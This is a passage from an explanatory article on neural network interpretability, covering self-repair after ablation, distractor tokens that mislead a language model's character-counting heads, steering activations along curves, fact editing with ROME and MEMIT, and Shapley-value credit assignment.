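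Compensation can also come from neurons that counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of opposition in most of the downstream parts they tested. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier estimate, because they replaced a true-or-false signal with its opposite, which may not shorten the residual stream.

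Studies from 2026 found compensation in other kinds of network too. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a middle or late layer made performance drop, but it recovered over the following layers. After an early layer was skipped, performance mostly didn't recover. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used the stricter kind of control in a vision model, comparing the removal of a block with unrelated disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

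### Telling repair from graceful loss

An ensemble of offset detectors can tolerate the loss of some detectors without self-repair, in which other parts of the network change their outputs. The remaining detectors produce the same outputs as before, as the cricket's wind neurons did, and the readout still has most of the information it needs. An experimenter who measures only the final answer can easily confuse this tolerance with self-repair.

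In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that removing a group of early parts together from transformers that reverse or sort sequences did 14 times as much damage as the individual removals predicted. This is evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't show that any part responded to the loss of another. In the Gaussian example, losing the detectors at 40 and 60 together does more than twice the combined damage of losing each alone, even though no other detector responds to the loss.

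A better test is to remove a part and freeze the suspected backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. Gong and colleagues did this for the name task in GPT-2 small. After they removed the three main heads, the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups then lowered the logit margin by a further 0.57. Freezing eight heads that their own method had selected lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, but this result varied too much to distinguish from zero.

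The predictions for the two cases are:

| Test | Offset detectors without repair | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Record the remaining parts after a removal | Their outputs stay the same | Some outputs change to compensate |
| Freeze those parts at their earlier outputs | No further damage | More damage |
| Remove two parts together | Can exceed the sum of the separate effects | Can exceed the sum of the separate effects |

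Rescaling can make all the remaining contributions grow at once, so researchers should hold it fixed as well. When Gong and colleagues did so, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much as it had with rescaling. Rescaling therefore can't explain most of the repair in that task.

If researchers ablated one of the three boundary heads in the same layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the other two would produce exactly the same outputs as before, because heads in a layer work in parallel. Only later layers could compensate, and some of these may contain other boundary heads.

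An experiment could ablate one boundary head and measure the error in the model's estimate at each number of characters remaining, first with later layers free to respond and then with them frozen. The difference between the two errors would show how much the later layers compensate for the missing head. The increase in error with the later layers frozen would show how much the ensemble itself loses, and it should be greatest where the missing head's output normally changes fastest.

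Self-repair also can't restore a distinction that the network has lost completely. Later layers could amplify the output of a lone boundary head, but they couldn't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17 unless that information reached them by another route.

### Misleading the counting heads

The heads that count characters share a weakness because they all depend on finding the last newline. In a git diff, a record of changes to a file, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of Haiku's counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to "@@" in such text.

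They then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

A simplified case shows how this could happen. The last line of the prompt has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. If the heads started counting from a point 20 characters into the line, they would count only 22 characters, with room for 28 more, so "aluminum" would seem to fit. Heads that specialise in different parts of the line would all make the same mistake, because they share a starting point.

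The researchers tested whether any odd pair of characters would do this by inserting 180 pairs at the same positions. Half of the pairs were a repeated character. The original prompt gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this probability moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters did not clearly lower the probability more than mixed ones.

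A few pairs did much more harm: "@@", two backticks, ">>", "}}", ";|", "||" and a backtick followed by a comma. Most appear in computer code or separate one piece of text from another. Pairs that distracted the counting heads more also tended to change the probability of a line break more.

The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text directly. If the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one. This fits a count that starts at "@@" and makes it less likely that the strange characters confused the model in a general way.

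The evidence for a shared shift is incomplete. Code-like characters could affect line breaks in another way, for instance by making the passage look like a program with different line widths. Attention from one newline to another also helps the model measure the width of finished lines, so the insertion may distort the model's estimate of line width, its count of characters in the current line, or both. If "@@" draws away only some of the heads, or only part of their attention, the rest should dilute the error.

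Probes could help distinguish these possibilities. The activations after an insertion should lie on the usual curve at the wrong count if all the heads shift together, but may fall off the curve if only some of them shift. Researchers could also restore the heads' original attention while leaving "@@" in the text. If the model then predicted the line break normally, the change in attention would be the cause of the error.

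Retraining Haiku might not remove the weakness. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of small transformers from different random starting values and looked for matching heads. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Haiku's main counting heads are in its first two layers. If early heads are equally consistent in large models, a retrained Haiku could learn similar counting heads and make similar mistakes.

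### Which faults can an ensemble resist?

Independent noise, scattered failures and a moderate error in one detector have little effect on an ensemble's estimate. The estimate is much less reliable when neighbouring detectors fail together or when all the detectors rely on the same wrong input. The working detectors also compensate less well for a broken one if the readout can't identify it.

Whole language models show a similar difference between scattered and targeted damage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal made the model useless. By contrast, researchers had to remove nearly 10% of all neurons at random before its accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero. Replacing the keystone neurons' weights with those of nearby ordinary neurons also caused a complete collapse, so the keystone neurons' specific weights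 matter.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports even more concentrated weaknesses across 21 models. Silencing three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion disabled a model with 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, silencing four neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13 to about 379,000 on a standard collection of articles.

These neurons are probably not offset detectors of a single quantity, because losing them damages language ability in general. But having many detectors can't protect a network from losing something they all need, such as a few critical neurons or the right newline. For character counting, a few heads that measured the line from a different landmark might therefore help more than many extra heads that start from the same newline.

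## How can a value held by many detectors be changed?

To change a value held by many detectors, an experimenter has to change their outputs together, to the combination that normally represents the new value. Changing only one output can produce a combination that matches no value, as in the three-detector example, and the effect then depends on the readout.

Take the row of eleven Gaussian detectors centred 10 units apart, with a true value of 50. The table shows what two readouts return after different changes, ignoring noise:

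| Change to the outputs | Closest row | Weighted average of centres |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the detector at 60 from 0.61 to 1 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| Raise the detector at 90 from 0 to 1 | 50 | 61.4 |
| Raise the detector at 90 from 0 to 2 | 90 | 67.7 |
| Set all eleven to their outputs for 60 | 60 | 60 |

Turning the detector at 60 up to its maximum moves the closest-row estimate only a quarter of the way from 50 to 60, because the outputs of the other ten detectors still match 50. Turning up the detector at 90 doesn't change this estimate until the detector's output passes about 1.7, far more than it normally produces, and then the estimate jumps to 90. The weighted average gives 61 or 68, neither of which is the old value or the intended one.

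Researchers who strengthen a single sparse autoencoder feature in a language model often get weak or erratic effects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that this happens when each feature covers one patch of a curve, so that strengthening it pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a similar idea into a mathematical model by assuming that later layers decode activations less reliably the further an edit pushes them from the surface where they usually lie.

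### Replacing the character count

Gurnee and colleagues changed the whole representation of the character count at once. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, where the line has 42 characters, they subtracted Claude 3.5 Haiku's average activation for a count of 42 and added its average for another count, *c*:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for *c*

This weakens the features that respond around 42 and strengthens those that respond around *c*, in the proportions the model normally uses. Whatever else the activation represents, such as the meaning of the current word, should stay mostly the same.

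The researchers made this change in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". They kept the two counts consistent by setting the one at "also" 6 characters lower than the one at "called". Changing a single layer might not have been enough, because attention heads in the next layers keep adding evidence for the true count.

They tried the edit with the full difference between the two averages, and then with only the part in the six dimensions of the count's curve. That part alone was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. A model that uses the count correctly should stop favouring a break once *c* is 40 or less, because "aluminum" then fits.

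The matching edit to characters remaining also changed the line-break prediction, and it used only two dimensions. This edit bypasses the boundary heads, whereas an edit to the count still has to pass through them. Both edits worked, which fits the proposed order of the steps.

An earlier study, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), made a similar replacement for days and months, which language models arrange in circles. In an early layer, moving an activation to another day's position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation.

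An edit also has to be made at a stage where the model has the value being changed. Feucht and colleagues patched parts of Llama-3.1-8B's activation for "three months after January" into its run on "one month after July". Replacing the starting month should produce February, replacing the number of months should produce October, and replacing the answer should produce April. Just before the neurons of layer 18, they could replace the starting month and the number of months separately, each within a few dimensions. Just after those neurons, they could replace the answer.

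### Why a straight path can skip values

Replacing one average with another moves the activation directly to its target. Most *steering* methods instead add a multiple of a fixed vector, which moves the activation along a straight line. The experimenter may want to stop partway along that line.

The simplified five-dimensional loop for character counts shows what can go wrong. Halfway along a straight line between two counts, the activation is the average of their two vectors. A readout that takes the dot product with the vector for each count would find these scores:

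| Straight path | Score of the middle count | Score of each end count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 20 to 60 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 20 to 70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

On the path from 20 to 40, the middle count, 30, has the best score, so the estimate rises gradually. On the path from 20 to 70, the middle count, 45, scores only half as much as the two ends, so the estimate stays near 20 for the first half of the path and then jumps to about 70. In this example, a straight path starts to skip the middle when its ends are a little more than 40 characters apart.

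### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

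Before editing anything, they checked whether answers that are far apart on the activation curve are also far apart on the output curve. The first two columns of numbers show the correlation between the distances, with the activation distance measured either along the curve or straight across:

| Quantity | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Departure from usual outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight |
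|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Distances along the curve match the outputs much better, but this is partly expected. Two curves that pass through the ages in the same order will usually have strongly correlated distances, because the distance along each curve grows with every year between two ages.

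The edits are better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from each value to every other value and recorded the model's answers at 50 points along each path. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, the probability jumped between values that aren't adjacent, as in the character-count example. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words together received more probability than any single value.

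The last two columns of the table show how far, in total, the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs along each path. On average, they strayed 2.8 times as far on straight paths.

The team also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the resulting paths followed the activation curve fairly closely, with an *R*² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight paths. The match was weaker for ages, with an *R*² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight paths.

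Both kinds of path have the same start and end points, so these results are about the values in between. They don't show that a straight edit fails when it goes all the way to another value's average. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where we expect activations to be arranged similarly to outputs. The difference between the paths might be smaller or larger in the layers that compute the answer.

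The result also extends beyond language and to quantities with more than one dimension. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved its representation of the car's position in a straight line, the predicted car became blurred or ambiguous partway through, then jumped to its destination. When they moved the representation along the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill. In another test, a language model learned a grid of words from its prompt, and steering along the fitted surface could change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged.

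### Changing the mean but not the spread

A straight edit can produce the intended value but also change something else. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so the researchers could read the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation directly from its output.

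The aim of one experiment was to change a model's estimate of the mean to 500 for lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. One edit moved the last layer's activation in a straight line towards the average activation for lists with a mean of 700. When the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation was much too large. Moving the activation along a curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

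Mixing two distributions suggests why. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Averaging activations doesn't average the outputs in exactly this way, but the averaged activations still combine signs of a low mean with signs of a high one.

The researchers also tried deriving the path from a set of probes, each trained to recognise one mean, instead of from the average activations. Edits along this path kept the spread roughly constant only for means between 300 and 500. The directions that are useful for reading a value can be arranged differently from the activations, so following the probes doesn't guarantee that an edit stays on the curve.

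### When is a straight edit good enough?

Shifting activations along a single direction works well for changing some graded properties. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found a "birth year" direction in the activations for a person's name. Shifting the activations further along it made a model give steadily later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper, from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968.

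In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited *verb bias*, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, such as "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". Language models tend to repeat the structure of sentences they have just processed. To capture this influence, the researchers averaged Llama-2-13B's activations on example sentences. They then moved the average along a single fitted direction to change the bias of the verb in the examples, and added the result to the model's activations on a new sentence.

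Normally, examples with a verb that favours "to her" push the model further towards that structure. When the researchers reversed every verb's bias, the relationship reversed. When they gave all the verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. The effect did not differ significantly whether they edited along one principal component, five or all of them.

This is good evidence that a straight edit can control a graded property, but the test measured a trend across 22 verbs, so it might not reveal individual verbs that missed their targets. Zhou, McCoy and Frank also acknowledge that their method assumes a linear representation and could miss a curved one.

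A curve matters more when it bends more sharply over the distance of the edit. If a point on a sphere of radius 100 moves 1 unit in a straight line tangent to the surface, it ends only 0.005 units above the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, the same move ends 0.41 units above it. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with two groups of artificial points on spheres of different sizes. When the sphere was large, following the curve had little advantage. When its radius was below about 1, straight edits strayed three times as far from the surface.

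A straight edit should therefore be good enough when the change is small or only its direction matters. It can also make a large change if it ends at the average activation for the new value, as in the character-count edit. Following the curve matters more for intermediate values, for quantities that wrap around, and when another property must stay fixed.

A successful linear probe doesn't show which case applies. If Haiku's character count lies along a curve shaped like a spring, moving an activation only in the direction the probe reads would be like moving straight up from a point on the wire. Half a turn higher, the wire is on the opposite side. The boundary heads compare positions around the curve as well as along its length, so they could still respond partly to the old count.

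### Lasting edits to facts

These edits disappear when the model starts a new run. A lasting edit has to change the weights, and most research on such edits concerns facts rather than quantities. One popular method, ROME, replaces a fact by changing the output weights of the neurons in one layer. A related method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

Both methods edit layers chosen using *causal tracing*. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. If restoring certain layers brings back most of the probability, those layers carry much of the information about the fact.

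Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers with the strongest tracing effects are not reliably the best ones to edit. They used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J, one layer at a time. At layer 6, the method's usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

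Much of that 94.7% may come from the last layer's lower success score. The average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the correlations were also near zero for other measures of success and other editing methods. Tracing was slightly more useful when the researchers taught the model to give the right answer despite the noise, a task that closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

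Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. This makes sense in a network that adds every layer's output to the same residual stream, because a strong enough contribution from any layer can outweigh the rest, much as an output of 2 from the detector at 90 outweighed the detectors around 50. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the answer normally comes from that layer.

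*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that most facts have the same best layer for editing, whatever the fact is about. This fits the earlier result that the choice of layer matters much more than where tracing locates a fact.

Tracing may be more useful for knowledge that takes several forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, edited rules from mathematics and physics, such as changing the geometric mean from √(*ab*) to √(*a* + *b*), so that 16 and 9 give 5. The model then had to give the new formula, describe it in words and apply it to numbers. In GPT-J, tracing pointed to layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and layers 13–15 for worked examples, so the researchers edited the two groups of layers separately.

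On Qwen2-7B, this method scored 65% for applying the new rules to numbers and 88% for consistency across the three forms. MEMIT scored 40% and 20%, but it edited each form independently, so the comparison mixes several differences. A more informative comparison kept the edits for the three forms separate and changed only the layers. Editing the traced layers instead of the usual block raised the score for applying the rules to numbers from 51% to 64%, but raised consistency only from 83% to 85%.

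That doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where to edit it, because Wang and colleagues used average results to choose layers for a whole type of knowledge. A stricter test would make the worked-example edits in many other layers to see whether the traced layers are best.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

Editors often edit several layers because it is hard to make the whole change in one layer without disturbing other knowledge. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The editor first works out a target activation for the output of the last edited layer, then divides the difference between the target and the current activation among the layers. For example, the first of three layers might aim to make a third of the change.

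Dividing the change among layers in advance doesn't account for how later layers respond to it. *DOW-KE* (2026) instead adjusts the weights of all the edited layers together, using the model's final answer to measure success. The optimisation determines how much each layer contributes.

In both methods, the layers work together to produce one new answer, but a lasting change to a quantity would have to work for every value. Suppose we wanted a model to break lines 5 characters early. In the simplified circle, we could change the query matrix of every boundary head so that it rotates the count forward by another 12 degrees. If we changed only one of the three heads, its output would be inconsistent with the other two, and their sum could be a point that matches no number of characters remaining.

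Edits spread over several layers can also have side effects that don't come from any single layer. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across five layers. For facts that the edits had not targeted, Anand measured how strongly the model preferred its remembered answer to a different one in a supplied passage. Before the edits, this preference varied widely from fact to fact. Afterwards, its spread was 38% smaller when the passage contained a plain false claim, and the model was worse at identifying the reliable answer. Its accuracy on questions answered using retrieved documents, some of them misleading, fell from 59% to 45%.

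Anand then applied the saved weight changes to the original model one layer at a time. No single layer's change altered the spread by more than about 3%. But leaving out any one of the five layers' changes removed roughly half of the combined effect. Someone who tested the layers one by one would have concluded that none of them was responsible.

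## Can a behaviour be credited to a single part?

If an experimenter removes the parts of a network one at a time, every part in a group may seem fully responsible for a behaviour, or none may. Two small arithmetic examples show how both mistakes arise.

### Two ways to misjudge a group

Suppose a network answers 36 + 59 with three detectors. One responds to answers between 88 and 97, one to odd answers and one to multiples of 5, and each adds 1 point to every number that fits it. The right answer, 95, gets 3 points, and no other number gets more than 2. Without the range detector, 95 ties with 85. Without the odd detector it ties with 90, and without the detector for multiples of 5 it ties with 91. If a tie counts as a failure, removing any one detector makes the network fail, so an experimenter could credit each of the three with the whole behaviour.

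A second network has five detectors for the same sum. Each gives one point to every answer that leaves the same remainder as 95 when divided by that detector's number: 5, 7, 8, 9 or 11. If the answer can be any whole number below 2,520, no other number shares more than three of these remainders with 95, so 95 gets 5 points and its closest rivals get 3. Removing any two detectors produces a tie. Without the detectors for 5 and 7, for example, 95 ties with 887. Removing only one leaves 95 ahead by 4 points to 3, so an experimenter who tested the detectors one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

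Mueller (2024) discusses the general problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Most experiments on networks test whether the result would change without a certain part. When several similar causes are each enough to produce the result, removing any one of them leaves it unchanged, so the experiment fails to detect all of them.

Experimenters can also start with a corrupted run and restore parts one at a time, as in causal tracing. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare removal with restoration by classifying groups of parts as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. They prove that removal finds complete AND gates but can miss members of an OR gate, and that restoration can miss members of an AND gate. In the language models they examined, OR gates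 typically linked backup routes for one function, while AND gates often linked different functions that were all needed.

The three detectors form an AND gate. The group of five needs any four, so removing one has no effect, and neither does restoring only one. Combining the two tests, as Chen and colleagues recommend, would still overlook this group if each test changed only one detector at a time. A search that keeps each discarded part out while testing the rest would detect it. After the search dropped one detector, the other four would all be necessary, and it would return those four. Which detector it dropped would depend on the order of the search.

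The choice of measure also matters:

| What the experimenter measures | Three detectors, one removed | Five detectors, one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | right → wrong | right → right |
| Lead over the closest rival | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Score of the right answer | 3 → 2 | 5 → 4 |

The score of the right answer falls by one point in both networks, the same amount that each detector adds. But this drop doesn't show whether the networks still get the sum right.

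### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, divides the credit by looking at every order in which the parts could join the network. If *v*(*S*) is the network's performance with only the set of parts *S* working, the value of part *i* is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* contains the parts that joined before *i*. In the first example, the answer becomes right only when the last detector joins. Each detector is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a value of 1/3. In the second example, the fourth detector to join makes the answer right. Each is fourth in 24 of the 120 orders, so each has a value of 1/5.

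The Shapley values add up to the whole network's performance, which here is one right answer. Scoring each detector by removing it alone would instead give totals of 3 and 0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that scores from leaving out one part at a time can't be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing the neuron for "no action" barely affected the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This connection normally suppresses the neuron, so without it the network outputs "no action" too often and the player freezes. Also cutting the input that excites the neuron restored the score. Removing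 the neuron alone therefore made it look unimportant, although it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. An exact calculation needs the network's performance with every possible subset of parts working. Five parts have 32 subsets, but 256 parts have about 10⁷⁷. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the parts, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 of them. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) also lists computation as a drawback, but its results suggest why it can be worthwhile. Removing the 20 neurons with the highest values for the class "carousel" cut an image classifier's accuracy on that class to 8%, while removing the 20 that another method ranked highest cut it only to 40%.

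The language model Mixtral-8x7B has 256 "experts", separate blocks of neurons that it switches between from token to token. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for these experts. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered the average accuracy on their tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing all seven others in that layer made no significant difference. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranking expert.

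Training can affect how much a network's accuracy depends on a small share of its neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then removed the 40 most important neurons. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one.

A Shapley value doesn't show whether the network can spare a part. Five detectors that were all necessary would also get 1/5 each. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a measure that separates the two cases. A voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's became decisive. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate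 wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Each of the three detectors has a responsibility of 1, while each of the five has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other detector must fail before it becomes decisive. These values measure how critical each part is, and they don't add up to a total that can be shared out.

An average can also hide where a part matters. The Gaussian detector at 50, for example, helps with fine distinctions only at values other than 50. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives a similar example, in which a musician's Shapley value measures the contribution to a whole performance but doesn't show when in the piece the musician contributed. Each string player in the example also has a small value because the others can cover for a missing one, even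 though the string section as a whole may be essential.

Fakhar and Hilgetag add that a Shapley value doesn't show what a part computes. They explained the frozen player by recording the neurons' activity and examining the connections.

### Four claims about a part

Researchers who say that a part "does" something can mean any of four things:

- **The part carries information.** A probe can read the quantity from its activity.
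- **The part is necessary.** The behaviour fails without it.
- **The part is sufficient.** The behaviour survives when the experimenter disables the other candidates.
- **The part's role carries over.** Moving its activity into a different prompt also moves the value or computation that it supposedly represents.

All eight detectors in the two arithmetic examples carry information about the answer, and none is sufficient. Only the first three are necessary.

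*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether evidence for the weaker claims about attention heads predicts that their roles carry over. The study used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. For each model and kind of question, Quirke looked for the five heads whose removal harmed performance on that kind much more than on the others. A simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy.

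The next test removed a head and restored its normal activity, either while the model read the question or while it produced the answer. This is weaker than a test of sufficiency because the rest of the model is working normally. The last test moved a head's activity from one question to a closely matched one that required a different computation.

The results for time questions in the model Qwen2.5-7B show why the last test needs controls. Removing the five selected heads typically divided the right answer's probability by about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved the head's activity from a question about adding time to one about subtracting it. This made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times as likely. But activity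 from another subtraction question made the same answer 3.8 times as likely, so the head was evidently carrying something broader about the prompt than the instruction to add.

Quirke ran the complete transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and no head passed every test. In Llama-3-8B, for example, restoring one head repaired all the damage to performance on questions about properties of numbers, but moving that head's activity to another question had almost no effect.

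Knowing that a behaviour needs a part can also suggest the wrong role for that part. When Quirke removed the five heads selected for arithmetic in Qwen, one of them accounted for most of the damage. In a larger test of complete answers, the damage to other kinds of question (up to 10%) was about as large as the damage to arithmetic (9%), so calling that head an arithmetic head would be misleading.

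The models may have a reusable representation of the computation even though the transfers failed. A similar intervention raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but it could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. Quirke had no example of a successful override in these models, so the method might miss a reusable representation even if one exists.

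The failures may also have occurred because the detectors are offset, so moving only one head's share of a value creates a mismatched combination. Moving a whole value can work, as it did when Feucht and colleagues patched sums into questions about months. But moving a larger unit doesn't always work. Quirke also found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separates addition from subtraction inside calculations such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. Adding it to the model's activations produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials either way.

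### Splitting the weights into new parts

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units for some behaviours. *Parameter decomposition* looks for better ones by splitting the network's weights. At the company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, plus a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A piece in an attention layer can include weights from several heads.

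A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. Training rewards it for choosing few pieces, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or completely removed. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser searches for others that damage the output as much as possible.

These hostile ablations reveal a mistake that a simpler test would miss. Suppose two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, so they could seem unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together. Removing only one changes the output, so both count as important under the stricter test.

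The stricter test doesn't fully solve redundancy. If only the final answer mattered, it could keep any four of the five arithmetic detectors and leave out the fifth. But the method compares all the output probabilities, so it might keep the fifth detector if losing it made the model much less confident.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. By contrast, when they trained larger dictionaries on the model's activations, they kept finding more features.

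The second layer has a *previous-token head*, which puts about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Researchers would normally credit this behaviour to that head, but several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. The decomposition traces the behaviour in all of them to one pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating any other query piece made no distinguishable difference.

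The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. Through this pair, one head attends many tokens back, two attend a short way back, and another attends only to very recent tokens. The heads resemble a set of offset detectors that share a part. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test whether later layers combine these heads to compute how far away the punctuation is.

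Changing the units doesn't remove the difficulty of dividing credit. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one important piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate losses, 0.389 and 0.304, add up to more than the joint loss of 0.501. Shapley values divide the joint loss into 0.293 for the first piece and 0.208 for the second.

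The two pieces therefore seem to overlap when measured by probability lost, but to reinforce each other when measured by ratios. Removing one divides the probability by about 3.5, and removing the other divides it by about 2.3. If these effects multiplied, removing both would divide it by about 8, but it divides it by about 12. Whether two parts seem to overlap or reinforce each other can depend on which of these measures is used.

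The number of parts that deserve credit also depends on the test. With the simpler kind of ablation, 14 parts were enough to predict the bracket, but this set failed completely under hostile ablations. An analysis that included hostile ablations kept 158 parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found six pieces that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the output of one so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o". The edit made "o" much more likely. For comparison, they trained small add-ons to the same weight matrix to make the same change. An add-on trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. The researchers chose this task because few pieces seemed to handle emoticons, so most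 behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

The decomposition is also less robust than intended. It partly withstood a search for the most damaging ablations when the search ran for about 20 steps, but after 160 steps the output was completely different. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore still matter a great deal.

### Describing a curve instead of its features

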